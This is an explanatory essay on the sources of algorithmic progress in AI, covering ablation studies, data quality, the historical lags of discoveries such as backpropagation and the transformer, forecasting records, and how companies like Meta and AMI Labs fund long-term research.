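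But Ho also finds a tenfold efficiency gain every year hard to believe, as he explains in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate would make DeepSeek-V3's training recipe about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. DeepSeek's designers changed several parts of the network, but those changes don't obviously account for a gain that large.

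### Where the gains came from

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular inventions. They began with ablations, experiments that change one component of a system at a time. They varied a small transformer's activation functions, encoding of word positions, normalization, learning-rate schedule and optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same error.

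Most of the changes saved less than a factor of two, and the choice between common learning-rate schedules hardly mattered. The gains also overlapped. The separate savings, including the one from replacing an LSTM with a transformer, multiply to a factor of 21.7, but the team measured a factor of 7.9 when they combined the changes in one model.

Some inventions were too hard to test this way, so the team took estimates from other papers. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, might save a factor of 2, better data a factor of 3, and better ways of dividing text into tokens a factor of 1.6. All of this together comes to a factor of about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

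The team suspected that some inventions save more compute in larger models. They trained LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million, tuning the learning rate separately for each kind of network. They then fitted the error above its irreducible minimum to a power law, A × C^−α, where C is the training compute.

| Network | A | α |
|---|---|---|
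| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Transformer with components from about 2017 | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The small difference between the exponents has large consequences. Their ratio, 0.093 to 0.067, is about 1.39, so an LSTM would need about 10^1.39, or 24, times as much compute to match the improvement a modern transformer gets from ten times as much. The transformer's advantage therefore grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in compute, and more than 200-fold over six such increases. By contrast, all the changes to the transformer's components since 2017 barely altered the exponent.

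The team extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the typical compute of a notable model in 2023, and attributed a factor of 352 to the move from LSTMs to transformers. The Chinchilla team's correction of Kaplan's scaling advice contributed a factor of 3.7, and the remaining inventions a factor of 2.6. Together, these factors multiply to about 3,360. On a log scale, the transformer accounted for 72% of the gain, and the transformer and the Chinchilla correction together for 88%. The remaining gap between this total and the 2024 estimate is only a factor of 6.5.

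The extrapolation is the weak point. Ho reviewed an earlier version that went as far as 10^23 operations and called that extrapolation heroic. The revised version still extends the LSTM curve to roughly 100,000 times the compute of the largest LSTM in the experiments. When the team changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the error at 10^16 operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction accounted for most of the gain in every case. The LSTMs may also have performed below their potential, since researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and less time on LSTMs. The Chinchilla figure assumes that companies followed Kaplan's advice before Chinchilla, which is unclear for many models.

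Even so, the experiments give good reason to doubt that the gain of 3 times a year reflects a steady supply of inventions. A company that invents nothing and only trains larger transformers will appear to make algorithmic progress if its models are compared with LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. The efficiency advantage of these models over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of 2. Most of the measured progress may come from a few large discoveries that became more valuable as companies trained larger models.

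The same pattern makes large discoveries hard to recognize. In the experiments, the transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at a high error level and 29 times as efficient at a lower one, which took more compute to reach. A laboratory with small computers would have seen a useful improvement, but little sign that it would be equivalent to having hundreds of times more compute a few years later. Some methods may even do worse than their rivals in small tests and better in large ones. Ho says that training for reasoning would probably have been a waste of time on a model as weak as GPT-2. Small tests can also make a method look better than it is. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

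Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 operations, methods may have improved only about 20-fold in total, less than the 32-fold gain in hardware that Moore's law implies over ten years. A researcher may therefore have the right idea but abandon it for lack of compute. This gives rich companies an advantage in both finding and using methods.

### New ideas or new datasets

Another group of researchers thinks that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really better data. Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI*, an essay by Jack Morris, names four breakthroughs and ties each to a source of data that nobody had used on a large scale before:

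| Breakthrough | New source of data |
|---|---|
| Deep neural networks (2012) | ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images |
| Transformers (2017) | Text from the whole web |
| Training on human feedback (2022) | People's ratings of model answers |
| Reasoning models (2024) | Programs that check answers, such as calculators and compilers |

Morris argues that the underlying techniques mostly existed by the 1990s, and that without the transformer, researchers might have found another way to learn from the web. He cites a group that spent about a year adjusting a different kind of network until it matched a transformer trained on the same data. This suggests to him that a dataset sets an upper limit on what any method can learn from it. He expects the next breakthrough to come from a source of data that nobody has properly used yet, perhaps video or robots, though he says it is hard to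 tell which. Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* had earlier suggested that collecting the right datasets might bring breakthroughs an order of magnitude faster than improving algorithms alone.

Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) makes a similar case about the years between breakthroughs, arguing that most of the progress came from better data. Companies moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered text, and then to synthetic text written by models. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue. Millidge grants that algorithmic changes such as new optimizers and reinforcement learning have begun to contribute more, but he thinks even reinforcement learning owes much to data. It began to work once pre-trained models could already solve some problems, because a model gets no reward to learn from if it never succeeds.

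The best test so far is *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, which Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published in September 2026. They took one published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on different combinations of the two. Each run used up to 10^19 operations, and they compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text improved results as much as using 12 times more compute, while updating the recipe over the same period was equivalent to 3.7 times more.

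The two improvements seemed mostly independent, in that a better recipe raised test scores by about the same amount whichever text the model learned from. But their compute savings did not multiply. Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, while multiplying the separate gains of 12 and 3.7 would give 44. As in the MIT ablations, adding up the gains from individual inventions would overstate their total.

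This result conflicts with the one from MIT less than it appears to. Patel and Han's oldest recipe is GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their experiment starts after the largest discovery in the MIT study. Both groups found that later changes to the transformer reduced the compute needed only modestly. Their measures also differed. Gundlach's team scored models on how well they predicted one fixed collection of web text, so choosing better training text can improve the score only a little. Patel and Han used test questions, and training on text that resembles the questions raises the score. Neither study went above about 10^19 operations, and Patel and Han suspect that filtering matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from both good and bad text.

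The argument in Morris's essay depends partly on what counts as an idea. UltraFineWeb, the 2025 dataset in Patel and Han's experiment, came from training a program to predict which text would improve a model. That counts as a new method even though it changes the data, not the network. Collecting more text in the old way would be scaling. The web also existed before 2017, and compilers existed before 2024, but someone still had to find out how to learn from them. Morris writes that each breakthrough made it possible to learn from its data.

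He may be right that another architecture would have come along. But if researchers had settled for LSTMs, as he suggests they might have, the MIT estimate implies that by 2023 they would have needed hundreds of times more compute for the same result. So even if the dataset limits what a model can learn, whether anyone can afford to train a model close to that limit depends on the method.

### Dividing the credit

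If a method is worth more at a larger scale, no single percentage can describe its contribution. The power laws from MIT show why. They give the following errors above the floor, with the figures for 10^22 operations extrapolated:

| Training compute | LSTM | Modern transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 operations | 3.36 | 2.80 |
| 10^22 operations | 1.33 | 0.78 |

Suppose the field moved from the top left of this table to the bottom right. Adopting the transformer before adding compute would cut the error by 17%, while switching to it after scaling up the LSTM would cut the error by 42%. On a log scale, the new method accounts for 12% of the same total improvement in the first case and 37% in the second. The Shapley value is the average of the two, about 25%. This divides the credit fairly, but it does not predict what would have happened without the transformer or without the extra compute.

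Scale and new methods also make each other possible. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argued that if computing had never become cheaper, researchers would not have made most of the improvements now credited to cleverness, because they could not have afforded the trial and error behind them. Patel and Han point out that much research on models went into making large training runs possible. As networks and clusters grow, training becomes unstable and memory runs out. Methods that solve these problems save little compute in a small test, but without them a company could not use the compute it had bought.

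*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore rejects the usual model, in which capability is the quality of the algorithms multiplied by training compute. It considers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. The evidence does not support going that far. Ho notes that AI capabilities improved over a recent year in which training compute hardly grew, and he thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

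It therefore makes little sense to ask whether past progress as a whole came from ideas or scale, though the question is useful for a particular choice, such as whether a company with a given model should spend its next billion dollars on chips or research. Forecasts of algorithmic progress also depend on the growth of compute. If shortages of power or money slow that growth, measured algorithmic progress will probably slow too, because companies will stop getting growing gains from discoveries they have already made. If compute keeps growing, efficiency can appear to improve for years without another discovery as large as the transformer.

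## How long earlier discoveries took, and who saw them coming

If AI needs another discovery as large as the transformer, earlier discoveries give some idea of how long the wait could be. Backpropagation, convolutional networks, attention and reasoning training all became central to AI, but the time this took ranged from under three years to more than forty.

### Backpropagation and convolutional networks

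Backpropagation makes it practical to train networks with many layers. Training requires calculating how a small change in each parameter would affect the network's error. Backpropagation starts from the error at the output and works back through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to combine the effect of each layer on the next. This gives the answer for every parameter at once, and the backward pass takes about as much computation as running the network forward, according to *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013). Changing one parameter at a time and rerunning the network would take 60 million runs for a single round of adjustments to a network with 60 million parameters.

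Seppo Linnainmaa described the efficient version of backpropagation in a 1970 master's thesis, with computer code. Jürgen Schmidhuber notes in his survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) that the thesis didn't mention neural networks. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had published a book on the limits of single-layer networks, which cannot even learn to detect when exactly one of two inputs is on. People were already training networks with more layers, which can learn this, but the book still discouraged researchers.

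Paul Werbos worked out in the early 1970s how to use backpropagation in neural networks, but he had trouble publishing the idea until 1981. David Rumelhart rediscovered it independently around 1982. In 1986 he, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the *Nature* paper that made it widely known. The small networks in those early experiments would probably have run on the computers of 1970, so most of the 16 years to 1986 went to connecting a known calculation with a known problem and persuading others that it worked.

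The 1986 paper appealed first to psychologists, because it showed that a network could learn its own representations of things, according to *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022). Machine learning researchers largely lost interest in backpropagation after a rival method, the support vector machine, did better at recognizing handwritten digits, which had been one of backpropagation's best-known successes.

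A convolutional network looks for the same small pattern, such as an edge, everywhere in an image. A detector that covers 3 by 3 pixels needs only nine parameters, however large the image. Connecting every pixel of a 256-by-256 image to every point of a map the same size would take more than four billion. Kunihiko Fukushima used this design in his neocognitron of 1980, which he modelled on cells in the visual cortex. *The Role Of Biology In Deep Learning* (2022) notes how closely today's deep convolutional networks resemble it. But Fukushima did not train his network with backpropagation. LeCun combined the design with backpropagation nine years later, in a 1989 network that read handwritten zip codes.

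Convolutional networks took another 23 years to win over researchers working on ordinary photographs. One such network, AlexNet, won the 2012 ImageNet contest with an error rate of about 15%, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. It had learned from ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures that Fei-Fei Li had begun working on in 2006. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun recalled that within months, in 2013, convolutional networks were in wide use for image recognition. Speech recognition had changed almost as fast. Within 18 months of the first papers on deep learning for speech, practically every such system on mobile phones used a neural network.

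### Attention and reasoning

In 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced attention to improve machine translation. Earlier networks compressed a whole sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers before translating it, which worked badly for long sentences. With attention, the network could use the entire original each time it chose a word of the translation. It gave every original word a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and drew mostly on the words with the largest weights.

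Their network still read the sentence one word at a time. In 2017, a team at Google found that attention worked without this step and built the transformer, which can process all the words of a training text at once. Google was using a transformer called BERT in its search engine by late 2019, and GPT-3 followed in 2020. The success with language surprised even LeCun, who had spent at least ten years trying to make the same kind of prediction work for video.

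Reasoning models grew out of chain-of-thought prompting, a technique that Jason Wei and colleagues at Google described in January 2022. They showed a model a few worked solutions so that it would write out its own steps before answering. This raised the score of the largest version of Google's PaLM model from 18% to 57% on a set of grade-school math problems. The technique did little for small models, so researchers could hardly have seen its value much earlier.

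Training models to reason came next. That March, Eric Zelikman and colleagues had a model attempt problems, kept the reasoning that led to correct answers and trained the model on it. An OpenAI team did something similar with GPT-4 in 2023 and reached 69.6% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The team meant only to teach the model to write its solutions in separate steps, but in *AI Forecasting: Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) suspects that this training also made it more accurate. OpenAI then scaled up reinforcement learning for reasoning and released o1 in September 2024.

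### Waiting for ideas and waiting for hardware

| Discovery | First statement | Next step | Wide effect | Total | Main reasons for the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1970 | 1986, use in neural networks becomes widely known | 2012, AlexNet | 42 years | Few people connected it with neural networks; then slow computers and too little labelled data |
| Convolutional networks | 1980 | 1989, training with backpropagation | 2012, AlexNet | 32 years | No effective training method at first; then slow computers and too little labelled data |
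| Attention and the transformer | 2014 | 2017, networks built around attention | 2020, GPT-3 | 6 years | Nobody had dropped word-by-word reading; then the cost of testing at scale |
| Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning | January 2022 | 2022–2023, training on successful reasoning | September 2024, o1 | 2 years 8 months | Models had been too weak; then the work of making the training effective |

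Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better. She calls the long neglect of neural networks "the lost decades". Neural networks mostly multiply large grids of numbers, which a machine could do in parallel, but ordinary processors (CPUs) work largely in sequence and move data through a narrow channel. Some companies and universities built parallel machines for AI in the 1980s and 1990s, but most suited logic programming better than neural networks. The few chips designed for neural networks were too expensive to improve without a consumer market.

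The solution came from the video game industry. In the 2000s, researchers began to use its GPUs for neural networks. Hooker cites a 2012 Google experiment that used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network to recognize cats, and a paper from the following year that reported doing the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

The two GPUs that trained AlexNet in 2012 were an enormous amount of computing by earlier standards, so Sutskever's point that it needed only two does not really contradict her. The training took roughly 5 × 10^17 operations. A fast workstation in 1989, at perhaps ten million operations a second, would have needed about 1,600 years, so LeCun could not have built AlexNet then even with the design. By 2012, however, many laboratories could have afforded the hardware, and researchers had been publishing experiments with neural networks on GPUs since 2004. In the last few years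 before AlexNet, the field therefore lacked a large enough set of labelled pictures and a team to combine the data, hardware and methods.

The transformer fits Sutskever's view better. He told Patel that its largest experiments used 64 GPUs of 2017, equivalent to about two of today's, and that o1's reasoning arguably didn't take especially heavy compute either. Researchers at several companies could have run the transformer experiments in 2015 if they had thought of the design. Hardware may still have helped the transformer beat rivals that read words in sequence, because they left GPUs partly idle.

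Hooker worries that the same thing is happening to newer ideas. Capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to deal better with rotated objects, ran reasonably well on CPUs but very poorly on GPUs and other AI chips. A new generation of chips took two to three years and $30–80 million to produce, by the estimate she cites, and chipmakers prefer to invest in uses they expect to last. She admits that it is hard to tell whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. But if she is right, today's huge data centres will speed up only discoveries that run well on them.

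### Whether the lags have shortened

The totals in the table fall from 42 years to under three, which could mean that new ideas now take effect much sooner. Some speedup is likely, because the field has far more researchers, computing and shared software than it had in 1980, and a company can put a promising result into a product within months.

Part of the trend, though, comes from when the table was made. In 2026, an idea first published in 2014 can appear in it only if it took 12 years or less to have a wide effect. An idea from 2022 that will transform AI in 2050 isn't in the table yet. The most recent ideas in the table would therefore all have short lags even if lags had not changed.

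The length of each lag also depends on which events are chosen as its start and end. LeCun's convolutional networks were already reading bank cheques in the 1990s, so one could reasonably date the first practical effect of such networks well before 2012. For reasoning models, starting with the reinforcement learning methods of the 1980s instead of the prompting paper of 2022 gives a lag of around 40 years.

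Famous cases are also a biased sample in other ways. People remember backpropagation partly because its long neglect makes a good story, while quick successes get less comment. For example, residual networks, which made it practical to train networks with over a hundred layers, won the ImageNet contest in 2015, the same year their inventors published them. The table also omits ideas that never worked, so a company can't use it to estimate how likely a promising idea is to succeed.

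Most importantly, these lags start when somebody first states an idea, so we can learn little from them about how long it takes anyone to think of it. Abundant computing could quickly bring the method that would allow continual learning into use if an old paper already describes it, but short lags after publication won't help while nobody has thought of it.

### Forecasts that failed in both directions

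People have been optimistic about AI since the field began. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, predicted that ten researchers would make a significant advance in a single summer. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) analyse this prediction in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. According to Transformer, the *New York Times* described the perceptron, a simple neural network of the late 1950s, as the embryo of a computer that would one day walk, talk and be conscious.

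Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1967, Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected researchers to have substantially solved the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. Both had good reason to be impressed by early programs that proved theorems and solved puzzles, but they badly underestimated how much was still missing, including a practical way to train large networks.

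Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, made the opposite mistake. In September 1933, he dismissed getting power from the transformation of atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and within weeks conceived of a nuclear chain reaction. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence of nuclear fission in December 1938, and Enrico Fermi's team ran the first reactor four years later. Rutherford was right that the methods of 1933 could not produce useful power, which corresponds to the insufficiency claim in the AI debate. But anyone who relied on that claim to rule out atomic energy within ten years would have been wrong.

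Go experts were also too cautious. The astrophysicist Piet Hut said in 1997 that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go. In 2014, Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that beating a top professional without a handicap would take perhaps ten years. AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol less than two years later.

The forecasts for the MATH benchmark are better evidence because the forecasters gave probabilities in advance and could earn money for accuracy. In August 2021, when the best AI score was 6.9%, Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned predictions from professional forecasters. *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that they expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%, far out in the tail of their distribution. They hadn't expected scores above 50% until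 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that forecast surprisingly optimistic. He had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record. Its members gave only about a one in four chance of a score above 50.3% even by 2026.

The record came from Google's Minerva, which had extra training on mathematical text and used chain-of-thought reasoning. The paper on chain-of-thought prompting had not yet appeared when the forecasters made their predictions. Google happened to publish the result on 30 June, the date the forecasts were for. A day earlier, the best score was still about 7%, and the forecasts would have looked too optimistic. When progress comes in jumps, a forecast for a single date can look good or bad by luck.

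The forecasters underestimated progress on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, predicting a score of 57.1% when the actual result was about 68%. But they overestimated progress on resisting deliberately misleading images. Some forecasts had improved a year later. The 2023 MATH result of 69.6% fell near the middle of the range Steinhardt had predicted, and he rated the forecasting site Metaculus at least as highly as himself. The new method had appeared by then, and forecasters mostly had to judge how far people would take it.

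### Two studies of larger samples

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined a database of 257 predictions about AI dating back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive, and Armstrong converted each of those to a single date. The dates often differed by 50 years or more, and many were about two decades after the prediction was made. Of the 62 predictions that the paper attributed to experts, 21 fell between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. The data did not support the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected end of life.

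The paper also concluded that experts did no better than anyone else, but this rested on a spreadsheet error. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts discovered that the column the authors had read as "expert" actually recorded how somebody had arrived at a prediction. As Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains, some people therefore appeared in both groups, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Armstrong and Sotala agree that they made the mistake. When Armstrong regrouped the data, he found clear differences:

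| Who made the prediction | Put AI 10–25 years ahead | Put AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working specifically on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

Each group is small, and differing opinions don't show which group is right. Published predictions are probably also biased toward early dates, because optimists are more likely to enter the field and editors are more likely to print exciting dates, as AI Impacts notes. When Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the early 1970s, most thought human-level AI was more than 40 years away, so Simon and Minsky may have been unusually optimistic even among their colleagues.

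Armstrong and Sotala's most useful point depends less on the data. They distinguish "grind", meaning progress through money and hard work, from "insight", which needs an unexpected idea. People estimate grind fairly well. Video game companies often miss their release dates, but seldom by absurd amounts. Mathematicians, however, rarely predict when somebody will prove the Riemann hypothesis, even though they know exactly what the proof must establish. With AI, nobody knows which insights are missing. Armstrong and Sotala conclude that a forecast based on grind deserves trust only if its author shows that no insight is needed.

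An unpredictable discovery need not cause a sudden jump in performance. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, looked for such jumps in 38 technological trends. The researchers projected each trend forward at its earlier rate and calculated how many years early a new result had come. If a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 in five years, it would have made 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years.

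In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) reports that 20 of the trends studied contained a jump equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and 15 contained one equal to at least a hundred. Many of these jumps were doubtful because the earlier trend was unclear, and only ten events produced a clear jump of more than a century. Nuclear weapons produced a jump equal to about 7,000 years of earlier progress in explosive energy per unit of weight. A superconductor discovered in 1987 raised the maximum superconducting temperature by the equivalent of 140 years of earlier progress, and the rate of progress then rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year.

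The group chose trends in which it expected to find jumps, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate. Even in this sample, important discoveries often left no large jump. Winning error rates on ImageNet had fallen from about 28% in 2010 to 26% in 2011, so AlexNet's 15% was only three or four years ahead of the trend in image recognition. The ratings of the best chess programs showed no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. A benchmark can therefore improve smoothly even when there has been a major discovery.

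### A simple model of unpredictable arrival

If a discovery could come at any time, the simplest assumption is that its chance of arriving is the same in every short period. This chance per unit of time, as long as the discovery has not yet happened, is called the hazard rate, h. The probability of an arrival within time t is then

P(by t) = 1 − e^(−ht)

If the hazard rate h is 0.1 per year, the discovery has a 39% chance of arriving within five years, 63% within ten and 86% within twenty. The average wait is 1/h, or ten years.

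Suppose ten years pass without the discovery. The chance of success in the next ten years is still 63%, and the average wait is still ten more years, just as a six is no more likely after many throws of a die without one. The probability of getting through the first s years without the discovery is e^(−hs), and the probability of getting through s + t years is e^(−h(s + t)). Dividing the second by the first gives the probability of going another t years without it, e^(−ht), which doesn't depend on s.

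This makes the familiar complaint that AI is always 20 years away less damning than it sounds. With a constant hazard rate of about 3.5% a year, the median date would stay 20 years in the future until the discovery came. But nobody knows the hazard rate, and a long wait is evidence that it is low. Someone who initially thinks 10% and 2% a year are equally likely should, after 20 years without success, give the higher rate only about a 17% chance. A careful forecaster who learned nothing else would therefore have moved the expected date further away.

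The model fails most obviously when research effort grows. If the hazard rate starts at 5% and grows 20% a year with the number of researchers, the chance of success within ten years is about 76%, compared with 39% at a constant 5%. The real increase would probably be smaller, because additional researchers often duplicate each other's work. The rate can also fall, as it probably did when people abandoned neural networks after 1969.

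Long historical averages are also a limited guide because the effort put into a technology changes over time. AI Impacts found about 0.001 clear jumps per trend per year that were each worth a century of progress at the earlier pace, which would give any one trend about a 1% chance of such a jump per decade. But some of its trends go back thousands of years, to times when hardly anyone was trying to improve the technology, so the rate for a heavily funded field today could be much higher.

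Discoveries also build on one another. Suppose AI needs two discoveries, the second can't start until the first is complete, and each has a hazard rate h of 10% a year. The probability of having both within t years is 1 − e^(−ht)(1 + ht). That is only 0.5% in the first year and 26% within ten years, compared with 63% within ten years for a single discovery. With two discoveries, waiting does shorten the expected time left, because the first may arrive in the meantime and cut it from 20 years to 10. AlexNet depended on a longer chain, since backpropagation, convolutional networks, GPUs and a large collection of labelled pictures all had to come first.

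Several groups often make the same discovery at about the same time. David Parker described backpropagation in 1985, between Rumelhart's rediscovery and the *Nature* paper, and LeCun proposed a version in his 1987 doctoral thesis. If five teams worked independently, each with a constant 5% chance of success per year, the chance of a second team succeeding within a year of the first would be only 18%. Frequent near-ties therefore suggest that all the teams' chances rise together when the necessary tools and earlier results become available to everyone. DeepSeek's release of R1 four months after o1 isn't evidence of this, because DeepSeek already knew that OpenAI had made reasoning training work. But when several groups are independently close to the same idea, one company abandoning it may delay the discovery very little.

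## How companies schedule and pay for research

A company looking for a new method has to decide in every budget whether to keep funding a search that has produced nothing yet. Scaling, which Sutskever described to Patel as a low-risk investment, is easier to approve because scaling laws predict roughly how much a larger training run will lower a model's error. A research director can't give a comparable estimate for a method that hasn't been found.

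Companies also find it hard to keep successful research to themselves. Sutskever said that when one company produces an advance, its rivals usually scramble to make something similar, and competition pushes prices down. He expects much the same after the next breakthrough. Rivals may not understand how the new system works, but they will learn from its release that something different is possible. The company that paid for the research therefore has to share the benefit of success, even though it would have borne the whole cost of failure.

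### How the planning horizon decides

Take a search with a constant hazard rate of 10% a year, as in the earlier example. Suppose the search costs $100 million a year until it succeeds, and the discovery then earns $1 billion a year. If the company plans T years ahead, the average time it spends searching within that period is

S = (1 − e^(−hT)) / h

where h is the hazard rate. It spends the other T − S years earning. Multiplying these times by the yearly amounts, and ignoring interest, gives:

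| Planning horizon | Chance of success | Expected cost | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9.5% | $95 million | $48 million |
| 5 years | 39% | $393 million | $1,065 million |
| 10 years | 63% | $632 million | $3,679 million |

A company that plans one year ahead expects to lose half of what it spends on the project and turns it down, while one that plans five years ahead expects to earn back more than two and a half times its costs. The discovery would have to earn nearly $2 billion a year for the first company to break even, but only about $370 million a year for the second.

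The project can still be a good investment despite its low chance of success in the first year. A short horizon hurts because the company pays from the first day but earns only after the discovery. If the company could sell the discovery for a lump sum on the day it arrived, the length of the horizon wouldn't matter, because expected cost and expected gain would grow in the same proportion as the horizon lengthened. A manager judged on yearly results has another reason to avoid the project, since nine times out of ten it will leave nothing to show.

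A rich company can reduce this risk by paying for several searches. With ten independent searches of this kind, at a total cost of $1 billion a year, the chance that at least one succeeds within a year is 63%. The company could reasonably plan on a success, though no manager could say which search would produce it. This works only if the searches are independent, because ten teams that rely on the same mistaken assumption will probably all fail.

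### How often the lead changes

Competition gives companies a reason to plan over short periods. Epoch AI tracked which model had the highest score on its Capabilities Index since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4 led for 352 days. Between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook it, and June 2026, 17 models held the lead, for a median of about seven weeks each. At that pace, a project as long as the development of reasoning models, which took two years and eight months, would span about 20 changes of leader.

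Epoch counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, and some of the increases are smaller than the margin of error. It also counts models, not companies, and a company often overtakes itself, as OpenAI did when o1 replaced o1-mini and GPT-5 replaced o3-pro. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1, led for a combined 194 days, and their individual leads were the two longest by any model since GPT-4's. A new method thus kept OpenAI ahead for longer than most ordinary improvements have kept anyone ahead, which is a commercial argument for research.

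A company can't count on having a new method ready when a rival releases a better model, but it can usually improve its existing model in time by training it further or letting it reason for longer. Sutskever calls this competition a rat race that forces companies into difficult trade-offs.

### Meta and its research laboratory

Meta is an example of a company that reorganized long-term research around shorter goals. In 2013, Mark Zuckerberg hired LeCun to set up FAIR, a basic AI research laboratory that published much of its work. Neowin's *Meta cuts 600 AI jobs from FAIR and other AI divisions* credits the laboratory with PyTorch, a free machine learning library that millions of people use, and with influential work on learning from unlabelled data. FAIR also built the first Llama language model, which Meta released in February 2023. That month, Zuckerberg created a separate product group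 for generative AI, which developed later versions of Llama.

Llama 4 disappointed many developers when it came out in April 2025. In June, Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data-labelling company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Cuts 600 Jobs in AI Division to Streamline Operations*. By the end of the summer, Meta had divided its AI staff into four groups: FAIR, a product group, an infrastructure group, and TBD Lab, which builds the company's large language models.

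In October, Meta cut about 600 jobs in the first three groups, while TBD Lab kept hiring. Neowin's article begins by placing all 600 in FAIR, which overstates the loss to basic research, since the cuts also covered product and infrastructure staff. Meta had promised to invest $72 billion in AI that year, as Nusca (2025) points out in *Meta cuts 600 AI jobs as it hires more*, so it was not short of money. In the memo announcing the cuts, Wang argued that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision and that each person would have more responsibility and influence.

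LeCun announced the next month that he was leaving Meta after 12 years. IO+'s *Europe's $1B AI bet* (2026) attributes his departure to fundamental disagreements about the future of AI. According to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026), LeCun told the RAISE conference in July 2026 that he had left to build world models. His 2025 announcement was friendlier to Meta: he said that many uses of his research lay outside Meta's business and that Meta would be a partner of his new company.

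Meta's cuts were arguably reasonable, because its language models had fallen behind and a larger basic research group was unlikely to fix that quickly. Six months after the cuts, Meta released Muse Spark, the first model built under Wang. It scores 154.6 on Epoch's index, about what OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had scored four months earlier. This doesn't show that the cuts helped, because Meta had also spent heavily on new staff and computers.

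Sutskever told Patel that Safe Superintelligence was raising money at a $32 billion valuation when Meta offered to buy it. He refused, but his co-founder left for Meta.

Meta's decision may have lost the company a future discovery, but the field may still benefit from it, because LeCun took his research programme with him and investors soon gave it more than $1 billion. The episode shows that a programme's place inside a large company can depend on how well the company's current products are doing, even when the scientific case for the programme hasn't changed.

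### Companies built to wait

LeCun's start-up, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said the company was starting with fundamental research, so nobody should expect a product in three months or revenue in six, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. The founders had hoped for €500 million. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* notes that the round raised €884 million when the company had neither a product nor a research result in its own name.

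If AMI Labs spent $100 million a year, like the company in the worked example, its money would last about ten years. It will probably spend faster as it grows. IO+ reported that it had a dozen researchers at launch and planned to have 50 within six months. LeBrun also joked that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to attract funding.

The published results are modest so far. In December 2025, before AMI Labs launched, LeCun and several engineers who joined the company presented VL-JEPA, a model with 1.6 billion parameters that answers questions about images and video. It reportedly matched the best 2-billion-parameter models while using about a third as many decoding operations. According to LeMagIT, the efficiency is more notable than the score. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in May 2026 gave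 theoretical support to the design but also found current models brittle.

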